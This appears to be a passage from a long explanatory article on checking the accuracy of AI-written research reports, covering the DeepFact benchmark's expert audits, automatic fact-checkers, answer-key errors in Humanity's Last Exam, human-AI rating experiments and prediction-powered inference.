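The pilot was informal, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Because of it, the researchers decided to check only a sample of each report, build software that made it easy to find a claim's context and take breaks, and measure the experts' accuracy instead of assuming it.

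### Choosing the reports and the claims

The test set has 15 reports, three for each of five PhD students. The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as first author and reviewed papers in their field.

The students wrote six questions each, on narrow topics they had published on or knew well. Three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, answered the questions. From each system, each student then chose the report they felt most confident checking, which should have made the task easier than checking a report chosen at random.

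Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 claims from each report. They graded each claim's importance to the report from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the main argument) and set a sampling quota for each grade. Under their example quotas, a sample of 40 would have 16 claims of grade 5, 14 of grade 4, eight of grade 3, two of grade 2 and none of grade 1.

Within each grade, the sampling favoured claims that looked risky. An AI agent called SmolAgents, which searches the web and reads pages, first labelled every claim. Claims it did not consider supported were flagged and given a weight above 1, while the rest got a weight of 1. Suppose a grade contains 30 claims, six of them flagged, and each flagged claim has a weight of 3. The weights total 24 + 18 = 42, so each flagged claim has a 3 in 42 chance of being drawn first, compared with 1 in 42 for each of the others.

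Excluding the deliberately altered claims, 27.0% of the test claims were unsupported. The sampling favoured suspicious claims, so this figure isn't the error rate of deep research reports. The sampling also probably makes SmolAgents look worse in the study's later comparison of checkers, because claims it had wrongly flagged were more likely to be included in the test.

### What 60.8% measures

The researchers planned to plant about a quarter of the claims. Of the planted claims, one would be supported for every four unsupported. In the final test set, 143 of the 621 claims were planted, and 120 of those were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to make them false. The experts' pay depended on passing this hidden check, so they had a reason to stay alert.

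The alterations were subtle. One report said that soil bacteria carry certain antibiotic resistance genes (ARGs) at a rate of "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells", and the altered version changed this to one in every 300. Another alteration swapped two papers, crediting each with the other's finding. A third changed a sentence about a study of people learning a language on Duolingo. The original listed persistence among several factors associated with better listening scores, and the altered version called it the primary factor.

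Working alone, the experts were right about 87 of the 143 planted claims, although they reported high confidence. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 altered claims, depending on how they did on the 23 unaltered ones. Specialists reading about their own research topic therefore missed at least a quarter of the planted errors.

It would be a mistake to conclude that experts are wrong about 39% of the claims in a typical report. Most of the planted claims were false, and a person who tends to believe plausible sentences does badly on such a set. Suppose the 23 unaltered claims were all sound, and the experts passed 21 of them and caught 66 of the altered ones. That gives 87 correct verdicts, as in the study. If the same experts checked claims of which only 27% were unsupported, and did equally well on each kind, their accuracy would be:

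0.27 × (66/120) + 0.73 × (21/23) ≈ 81%

They would still miss 45% of the errors, which is the more worrying number for a benchmark meant to test whether programs can find errors.

We also don't know whether real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. A swapped citation in an otherwise accurate sentence may be harder to notice than an invented trial. But a planted error has a known answer, while a real claim may depend on conflicting studies, as with metformin.

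Finally, five people is a small sample. If the 143 verdicts were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 53% to 68%, but each person supplied many of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. The test shows that careful specialists can miss a lot, but the exact figure could easily differ for another five.

### One claim through audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues responded by making the labels revisable. They call the procedure audit-then-score, because disputes about the labels come before any checker gets its score. Suppose an expert read the altered sentence about soil bacteria, found the number plausible and marked it "supported". The procedure would go like this:

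1. An AI agent, the challenger, receives the sentence and the report it came from. It searches for evidence and returns a verdict with reasons. Here it might say "contradictory", because the sources put the rate at no more than one in 1,000.
2. A program compares this verdict with the current label. They differ, so the agent's verdict becomes a challenge. If they had matched, the label would have stayed as it was.
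3. The expert, now acting as auditor, compares the agent's reasons with the existing ones and accepts the challenge only if the agent has better evidence or reasoning.
4. If the expert accepts, the label and its rationale change, and a new version of the benchmark replaces the old one.
5. The researchers score the agent against the new version.

In an ordinary benchmark, the agent would have lost a point in this example for being right.

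The experts went through this three times, with a different challenger each time. The first was SmolAgents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second was the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on the same model, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The researchers did not tell the experts how accurate any challenger was, only that both the agent's verdicts and the experts' own contained errors.

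| Round | Challenger | Experts' accuracy on planted claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The final gain, from about 86% to 90.9%, is probably not due to one or two unusual reports. Huang and colleagues recalculated it 20,000 times on random selections of the 15 reports and got a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. But this method treats the three reports from each expert as independent, so the real interval should be somewhat wider.

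### When experts changed their minds

The study also reports who was right before and after an audit. The percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 143. They start at 60.8% and end at 80.4%, so they evidently describe the first audit round.

| Expert at first | Agent | Planted claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
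| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |

When experts were wrong and the agent was right, they accepted its answer in 32 of 40 cases (80%). Experts who were right were misled by a wrong agent in 4 of 23 cases (17%), a mistake known as over-reliance. The second percentage is very uncertain because there were so few cases.

Altogether, the experts settled 51 of these 63 disagreements correctly, or 81%. Always siding with the agent would have settled 40 correctly. Across all 143 claims, the agent alone was right about 104 (73%) and the experts alone were right about 61%. After the audit, accuracy was 80%. So the experts improved on the agent's results, even though they were less accurate than the agent on their own.

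In one example from the study's set of computer science reports, an expert caught an error that DeepFact-Eval missed. The report said that some researchers had proposed training a special model to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval found a paper that described earlier work that way and marked the sentence as supported. The expert checked the earlier work and found that it had used existing language models as judges, without training a special one.

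The expert's reasons are not always so convincing. A report on HIV prevention said that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injection to daily pills. The expert marked this "contradictory", mainly because the trial was not due to finish until December 2025 and the press release cited in the report did not mention it. But an unfinished trial can publish interim results, and the omission shows only that the citation was bad. By the study's own definitions, "inconclusive" seems the better label. The difference does not affect the checkers' scores, because Huang and colleagues merge the two labels into "unsupported", but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the trial had found this.

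### What the audits cost

The whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, which would cost more than $12,000 at $30 an hour. Of its 944 claims, 621 are the test claims. The researchers' own team checked the other 323, which come from five computer science reports.

On the test set, the first unaided pass took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audit rounds took the rest. The number of claims needing work fell with each round, and the time per claim fell until the second audit round. If the test claims took their proportional share of the 400 hours, the experts spent about 17 minutes per claim in the first pass, nine in the first audit round, and five in each of the last two. By the audit rounds, the experts already knew the reports, and the agent had found evidence for them to read.

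Someone with a smaller budget could skip some disputes. Huang and colleagues replayed their data as if the experts had examined only a random share of the disagreements in each round. Final accuracy would have been 76.2% with a quarter of them examined, 85.3% with half, and 89.5% with three quarters. Examining the last quarter added only 1.4 points.

DeepFact also tested a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if the expert and a second AI agent both accepted the challenge. Accuracy was slightly higher than under the original rule after the second round (88% versus 86%), but lower after the third (90.2% versus 90.9%). Requiring the second agent's agreement seems to block about as many good changes as bad ones.

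### How well the automatic checkers did

Huang and colleagues tested several automatic fact-checkers against the revised labels. SAFE, which uses search snippets to judge short claims, classified 55.9% of the sentences correctly. DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents, reached 83.4%.

DeepFact-Eval checks a claim in up to two steps, each with up to five search queries. It keeps at most 40 sources, has a cheaper model summarise the full documents, and then follows up on the technical details that determine whether the claim is true. This takes about half a million input tokens per claim. To save money, it can check five or ten claims together when they depend on overlapping evidence.

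Accuracy hides an important difference between the checkers, because a checker can accept too much or reject too much. The published figures include recall (*r*), which here means the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and precision (*p*), the share of accepted claims that are supported. If *s* is the share of all test claims that are supported, then:

share of unsupported claims accepted = *r* × *s* × (1/*p* − 1) / (1 − *s*)

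The published scores imply that *s* is about 0.61, which gives the fourth column below. The researchers turned GPT-Researcher, an open-source deep research system, into a checker.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 77% | $0.18 |
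| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | about 43% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 20% | not given |

A program that accepted every claim would score about 61%, which is better than SAFE. SAFE does let through few bad claims, but it rejects most of the good ones, because a snippet rarely contains enough to confirm a specialist claim. On the mostly general questions in the FaStFact collection, it had the opposite fault and accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims. Someone who calibrated SAFE on everyday facts would therefore misjudge how it behaves on research reports.

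GPT-Researcher accepts nearly every claim, correct or not. It tends to treat a source on the right topic as support for the exact claim, and letting it search more did not help.

Huang and colleagues describe the loss from checking claims in groups as minor. Accuracy falls by seven points, but the share of unsupported claims that get through nearly doubles, from about 23% to 43%. A scientist looking for the errors in a particular report would probably do better to pay to have each claim checked separately.

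An expert's time costs about $12.50 per claim, so checking the hypothetical benchmark of 100,000 claims by hand would cost $1.25 million. At OpenAI's prices from December 2025, DeepFact-Eval would cost $116,000 if it checked each claim separately and $21,000 if it checked them in groups of ten.

### Would a second look have been enough?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better as auditors than as one-shot labellers. But auditing changed several things at once. The experts had more time and the agent's evidence, they already knew the reports, and they could see from the disputes which claims to recheck. The study had no comparison group that rechecked claims without an agent, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

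Extra time alone might have helped a lot. The audit rounds added about half the time of the first pass, and the pilot had shown that people miss things when they are tired. Experts who rechecked the disputed claims on another day, without the agent, might have caught some of the planted errors. To test this, an experiment could give some experts only a list of claims to recheck and others the same list with the agent's verdicts and evidence.

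The steady rise from round to round does not settle the matter either, because the experts gained practice as the challengers got stronger, and everyone met the challengers in the same order.

The agents' evidence probably helped the experts settle disputes correctly. In the first round, the experts mostly changed their verdicts when the agent was right and kept them when it was wrong. If a dispute had merely made them doubt themselves, they would have abandoned more of their correct verdicts. But careful rereading alone could produce the same pattern, so it is fairly weak support for the effect of the agents' evidence.

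### Does the benchmark favour its own checker?

DeepFact-Eval helped revise the labels in two of the three audit rounds, and the researchers then scored it against those labels. If an expert accepted a mistake because of DeepFact-Eval's output, that mistake now counts as correct, and a competing system loses credit for disagreeing with it. The researchers did not use SAFE or GPT-Researcher to challenge any labels.

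In the first audit round, the agent led experts to abandon a correct verdict on 4 of the 143 planted claims, or 2.8%. If DeepFact-Eval had done this at the same rate in both of its rounds, roughly 35 of the 621 labels would wrongly favour it. Each could add one correct answer to its score and take one from a rival's, so up to 11 points of its measured 14.3-point lead over GPT-Researcher could come from these wrong labels.

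The real bias is probably much smaller. DeepFact-Eval is more accurate than the agent in the first round, so it had fewer mistakes to pass on, and its rivals would have made some of the same ones. Nobody could revise the verdicts on the planted claims, and no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on those either. The bias would still be easy to check by scoring every checker against the labels from before DeepFact-Eval took part.

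Huang and colleagues also ran their checker on three older benchmarks that it had not helped create. It agreed with 84.6% of 188 labels in SciFact, which tests scientific claims against abstracts, and with 82% of 200 labels in Factcheck-Bench, a set of more general claims. It agreed with only 55% of 200 labels in ExpertQA, where experts had labelled sentences in AI answers to their own questions.

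Many of the disagreements came from labelling errors in the older benchmarks. SciFact, for example, labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The abstract behind the label reports no convincing link for common variants of the CHEK2 gene, but it also mentions a rare mutation that was more frequent in patients than in healthy people (odds ratio 2.26, with a 95% interval that just included 1). Other researchers treat such mutations as a known risk, so the claim is false as written. In ExpertQA, experts re-labelled 30 disputed sentences without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

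After these corrections, Huang and colleagues report that their checker is 94.7% accurate on SciFact. This figure is too generous because they rechecked only the cases where the checker and the benchmark disagreed. The recheck could raise the checker's score but not lower it, since any case where both gave the same wrong label still counted as correct. A fair estimate would also require rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

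### Mistakes that experts and agents share

Audit-then-score has the same gap. It starts from a disagreement, so a label stays wrong if the expert and the agent make the same mistake. In the first audit round, both were wrong about 16 of the 143 planted claims, and the experts corrected none of those. Even a perfect judge of the disputes could have got at most 127 claims right, or 89%.

The expert's and the agent's mistakes overlapped barely more than chance would predict. The expert got 56 of the 143 claims wrong and the agent got 39 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be wrong on 56 × 39 / 143 ≈ 15 claims, and both were wrong on 16. This is somewhat encouraging, because a different challenger can find some of what the first one missed. By the third round, only 13 of the 143 labels were still wrong.

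This may not hold for ordinary claims. An altered sentence contradicts evidence that somebody can find. But if a famous paper is wrong, or its title overstates its results, the expert and the agent may both trust it. The metformin study is a plausible example. Planted claims can't measure such errors unless the people who plant the claims already know about the errors.

The later checks on the labels don't close this gap. About a month after the audits, the experts labelled the ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. But this time they could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons, and people can repeat their mistakes. The experts also confirmed 99.3% of the verdicts on the planted claims, after the researchers had shown them how each claim had been made.

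Future versions will rely on experts even less. Huang and colleagues had the three agents audit each other, and every pairing was more accurate on the planted claims than the audited agent alone. They plan to let agents handle most updates and to bring the experts back once the updates have changed more than 5% of the 944 verdicts (about 47). They would use hidden planted claims to detect any drop in accuracy. However, two of the three agents run on the same language model and two share the same design, so they probably miss some of the same errors. A steady score on planted claims would not show that the other labels were still correct.

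### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert-made answer keys also contain errors in benchmarks with much simpler answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions with short or multiple-choice answers that a program can mark. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised it, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions. The *Nature* paper on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

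In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its own agent on the chemistry and biology questions. It then used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the text-only questions in those subjects, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse concluded that published research directly conflicted with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

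One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only about five atoms of it, theory predicts that it is a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. Another question asked what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the official answer was nectar. FutureHouse could find no such record. That is weaker evidence of an error than a study showing the opposite, since FutureHouse may have missed a record.

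The way the organisers collected the questions probably explains much of this. They accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and they offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A model "fails" a question if its answer differs from the official one, so a question with a wrong official answer passes this test easily. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If only 4% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those got through, they would make up about 2,800 of the 13,000, or more than a fifth.

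Human reviewers were supposed to catch such cases. They had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question had one to three reviews in the first round before the organisers and other experts approved the final set. But the instructions did not require reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Huang and colleagues' experts spent about three times that long per claim on their first pass and still missed many errors.

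The organisers responded with their own review. In the September 2025 revision of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put expert disagreement at about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure would be 25%, they say, if a single dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They also argue that this much disagreement is normal for expert-level benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree about complex questions.

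Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting a question as disputed. The defence that experts often disagree is reasonable for open medical questions but weak for an exam whose questions are supposed to have one indisputable answer. FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, since it builds the kind of tool it used for the audit. But even if the organisers' lower figure is right and 18% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82%. This mattered little when GPT-5 scored 25.3%, but it makes scores near the top of the scale hard to interpret.

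The exam's answer key is now open to revision too. Scale AI had already set up a bounty for people who reported serious errors, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the exam by a team at Alibaba. There is also a rolling edition, which had 2,477 questions when *FUSE* (2026) used it for its experiments. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both took the same version. Huang and colleagues similarly ask anyone who reports a score on their own benchmark to name the version.

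## Google DeepMind's rating experiment: sending only doubtful sentences to people

DeepFact's specialists judged every test claim before any program challenged them, and that first pass took most of their time. People have less work if a program judges every claim first and they judge only those on which it has low confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. The combination was more accurate than the program or the people alone, and people had to rate only about one sentence in seven.

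### Measuring the program's confidence

The program was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. Like SAFE, it split each sentence into claims and searched the web. It then quoted its evidence, explained its reasoning, and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

A single run gives a verdict but doesn't show how much to trust it, so the researchers ran the program 50 times on each sentence. After they discarded badly formatted runs, an average of about 33 per sentence remained. They took the most common verdict as the program's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the program's confidence. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence is always between 50% and 100%.

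The experiment accepted the program's answer if its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of human raters. For a sentence with 33 valid runs, a 21 to 12 split gives 64% confidence, so the program's answer stands, while a 20 to 13 split gives 61%, so the sentence goes to the raters.

This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Jain and colleagues emphasise calibration, which means that when a program's confidence is 70%, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. Their program was fairly well calibrated. But confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A program that was right 88% of the time and reported 88% confidence for every sentence would be perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence wouldn't help decide which sentences to send to people.

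People must also rate the sentences they receive more accurately than the program does. If they got those sentences wrong just as often, asking them would not improve the ratings. The rule therefore depends on people and the program making different mistakes.

### What the combination gained

In the first experiment, 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, rated the sentences without help from the program. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings on average.

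| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Single rater, on average | 75.1% | not given |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Combination | 89.3% | 71.3% |

An appendix gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the majority of raters, but the program was more accurate than either figure. The gain from the combination is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

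(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That is about 30 more correct verdicts. People also rate 85% fewer sentences, which is the more impressive gain. At the first experiment's pace of about 25 ratings an hour, rating every sentence 5.5 times would take roughly 420 hours, and rating only the doubtful ones would take about 60. The real saving is probably somewhat smaller, because doubtful sentences are likely to take longer to rate.

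The 89.3% is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these same sentences. The threshold worked again with new human ratings collected later, but those ratings were for the same sentences, with the same confidence scores from the program.

A more serious problem is that people never see the program's confident mistakes. Of the roughly 236 sentences the program got wrong, 111 were among the doubtful ones and 125 were sentences it was confident about. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, the combination would have reached only 93.5%.

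### What to show the raters

The program's output could also help people rate the doubtful sentences, but it might mislead them, because the program was less accurate than they were on those sentences. Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the program's output, and one saw an argument for each of the two verdicts.

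The table shows the accuracy of single raters in three of the groups. The researchers don't state the figure marked "about", but it follows from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | Program right | Program wrong | All doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the program | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

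Showing raters only the evidence helped when the program was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the program's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but also led raters to accept its mistakes, even when they could see that its confidence was low. Search results without selected quotations made little difference. The opposing arguments also made little difference, perhaps because raters ignored them.

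The researchers warned raters that the program could be wrong, and in a further test they offered to double the pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters who saw the program's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on its mistakes than raters who worked alone.

The harm from showing verdicts with reasoning is well supported (p < 0.001). The benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain (p = 0.023). The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, so if none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this good. Evidence alone was also not significantly better overall than evidence with reasoning and verdicts.

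A separate experiment makes the result more believable. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the full article, three relevant passages from it, or an AI explanation of the answer. By our calculation from the published averages, they caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the passages, and only 41% with the explanation. They were fastest with the explanation, taking 25 seconds per answer compared with 46 for the full article.

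The passages may work less well when an answer combines information from across an article. For these answers, accuracy was highest with the full article, although the difference from the passages was not statistically significant. A scientific synthesis is more like these answers than like the answer to a simple question, such as where a study took place.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found less reason to worry about explanations. Their 208 online participants could always open the evidence, and explanations did not significantly increase how often they used a wrong AI prediction. However, even the group without explanations saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes if the verdict had been hidden.

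### When raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues next gave quoted evidence to a larger group of raters and took a majority vote. The majority was right about 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. The combination of human and AI ratings was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when raters had no help.

But this group could include people from the earlier experiments, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The next wave of experiments suggests that it explains a lot. Single raters without help were now right about 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer gave them a significant advantage:

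| What practised raters saw | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the program | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| All of this, plus the program's confidence | 88.9% |

Overall, the fullest help now lowered single raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). All four combinations still beat the program alone, so sending doubtful sentences to people remained worthwhile. The best way to help them had changed within the same study, and a design that suits newcomers could easily be wrong for specialists.

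### Less success on other tasks

Jain later led two studies that tried the approach on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, included difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. They chose their thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, which avoids the earlier problem. On the test questions, the AI alone scored 68.9%, people alone 49.9% and the best combination 69.3%. The study was far too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points.

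People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which left little to gain from asking them. This is unsurprising for the science questions, because the participants were not specialists. They scored 44% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the AI's 68%. Xu and colleagues note that the results might be very different with experts.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger potential gain. The study used 3,957 items, mostly about cultural knowledge, people's values, deception and unsafe actions by AI. People scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%, but their mistakes differed so much that always picking whichever was right would have given 78.0%. The rules the researchers tried fell far short of this. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule in each scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

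The main obstacle was that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 73% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration overall but did not necessarily make them better at identifying errors.

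### From chatbot sentences to scientific claims

The original experiment used sentences from ordinary conversations with the chatbot, which are easier to check than those in a deep research report. The researchers give the example "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Raters spent about two to four minutes on each sentence, while DeepFact's specialists needed about 25 minutes per claim.

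Agreement between runs may also be a worse guide to truth in science. Repeating a search can reveal that a program is inconsistent, but not that it makes the same mistake every time. For example, all 50 runs could rely on the title of the metformin study. Confidence would then be 100%, and no specialist would see the claim.

The reference labels also came from people. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but they don't give an error rate. If the trained raters and the online workers made similar mistakes on hard sentences, those mistakes would count as correct answers and the results would overstate the advantage of asking people, a risk that is greater for specialist claims.

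Fifty runs can also cost more than the expert they are meant to replace. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so running it 50 times would cost $58, compared with about $12.50 for a specialist. Five runs would cost $5.80 but give a much cruder measure of confidence. A cheaper checker would help if it were accurate enough on specialist claims.

### Why specialists gained from seeing verdicts

DeepFact's specialists improved when they saw an AI's verdicts and reasons, which seems to contradict the advice to show only evidence. But the two studies' results are more alike than they appear. The table below separates the claims the AI judged correctly from those it misjudged. The specialists' figures come from the first audit of DeepFact's planted claims.

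| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Online raters without help | 71% | 62% |
| Online raters shown evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
| Specialists before the audit | 62% | 59% |
| Specialists after the audit | 92% | 49% |

The AI's mistakes misled both groups. The specialists came out well ahead because they gained about 31 points when the AI was right, twice the online raters' gain, and lost only 10 when it was wrong.

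The AI was also right more often in DeepFact, on 73% of the planted claims compared with 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. This is partly because the routing rule selects sentences the program finds difficult. But the difference in AI accuracy explains only a small part of the contrast. If DeepFact's AI had been right 60.5% of the time, and the specialists had responded in the same way, their accuracy would still have risen by about 15 points instead of 20.

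The rest could come from the people, the task or the procedure. Specialists may be better at judging whether a source settles a claim. Most planted claims contained a deliberate error, which may be easy to recognise once somebody points to the right paper. The specialists in the audit by Huang and colleagues were rechecking claims they had already judged, while the online raters saw the AI's verdict before giving their own.

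The existing data can't separate these explanations. DeepFact did not test specialists who saw only the evidence, so its specialists might have done even better without the verdicts.

Experiments in medicine suggest that expertise alone is not enough to protect against AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians scored 84.9% when the recommendations were free of errors and 73.3% when the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better on their own.

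An earlier experiment does compare how specialists with different levels of experience perform when given right and wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

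These results make it risky to assume that specialists will overrule a bad verdict, although reading a mammogram is different from searching the literature. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them advice, and giving them evidence without a verdict. Specialists could check scientific claims this way, but neither the DeepMind experiment nor its two follow-ups tested these methods with specialists.

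## Prediction-powered inference: correcting many machine labels with a few expert ones

In the DeepMind experiment, people never saw the sentences the program was confident about, so its confident mistakes stayed in the results. Someone who only wants to know a system's factual precision can correct for such mistakes without finding each one. A machine labels every claim, experts label a random few hundred of them, and the differences between the two sets of labels show how far off the machine's average is. This method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects only the average, not the individual labels.

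### Why the machine's average needs correcting

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that evaluators usually have to choose between an imprecise estimate from the few claims with expert labels and a biased one from the many claims with only machine labels. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators either treat the machine's labels as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as varying the prompt and combining the answers.

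The error in the machine's average equals the share of claims it wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. Suppose 80% of a system's claims are true and the machine labels 90% of all the claims correctly. Its average will be 90% if all its mistakes are wrong acceptances and 70% if they are all wrong rejections.

A judge's bias can change the ranking of systems only if it differs between them, which it usually does. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge then marks a system down only on questions where the system is right and the judge is wrong, so the best system gets the lowest score.

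Something similar happened with real systems when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for ranking ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama answered about 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting ranking was far from the correct order. The researchers also show that if all we know is that a judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, we can trust its ranking of two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 20 percentage points.

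### The estimator

The method got its name from a 2023 paper in *Science*, although Dorner and colleagues point out that an essentially equivalent one existed by 2018. Count each label as 1 if it says "supported" and 0 if it does not. The estimate of factual precision is:

*λA* + (*y* − *λa*)

- *A* is the machine's average label over all *N* claims.
- *y* is the experts' average label over the *n* claims they checked.
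- *a* is the machine's average label over those same *n* claims.
- *λ* is a weight that sets how much the machine's labels count.

The bracket is the average, over the expert-labelled claims, of the expert label minus the scaled machine label.

The bias cancels because the *n* claims are a random sample of the *N*. If the machine accepts a share *f* of claims in the long run, then *A* and *a* both equal *f* on average. If experts accept a share *θ*, then *y* equals *θ* on average. The expected value of the estimate is therefore *λf* + *θ* − *λf* = *θ*. This holds for any weight *λ* fixed in advance and any machine, however inaccurate.

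The machine's contribution may be easier to see if we write the estimate as *y* + *λ*(*A* − *a*), which is the experts' own result adjusted for chance differences between the sample and the full set of claims. If the machine accepts a smaller share of claims in the sample than overall, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate goes up.

### An example with 200 expert labels

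Suppose a machine labels 10,000 claims and experts label 200 of them. The true precision is 80%, and the machine agrees with the experts 90% of the time, with as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections. Out of every 100 claims, we would expect:

| | Machine accepts | Machine rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 75 | 5 |
| Experts reject | 5 | 15 |

The covariance between the two labels is 0.75 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.11. Each label has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The correlation *ρ* is therefore 0.11 / 0.16 ≈ 0.69. The best weight is the covariance divided by the variance of the machine's labels, which is also about 0.69 here.

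With 200 expert labels and no machine, the standard error is √(0.16 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. With the machine and the best weight, it is:

√(0.16 / 200 × (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))) ≈ 2.1 points

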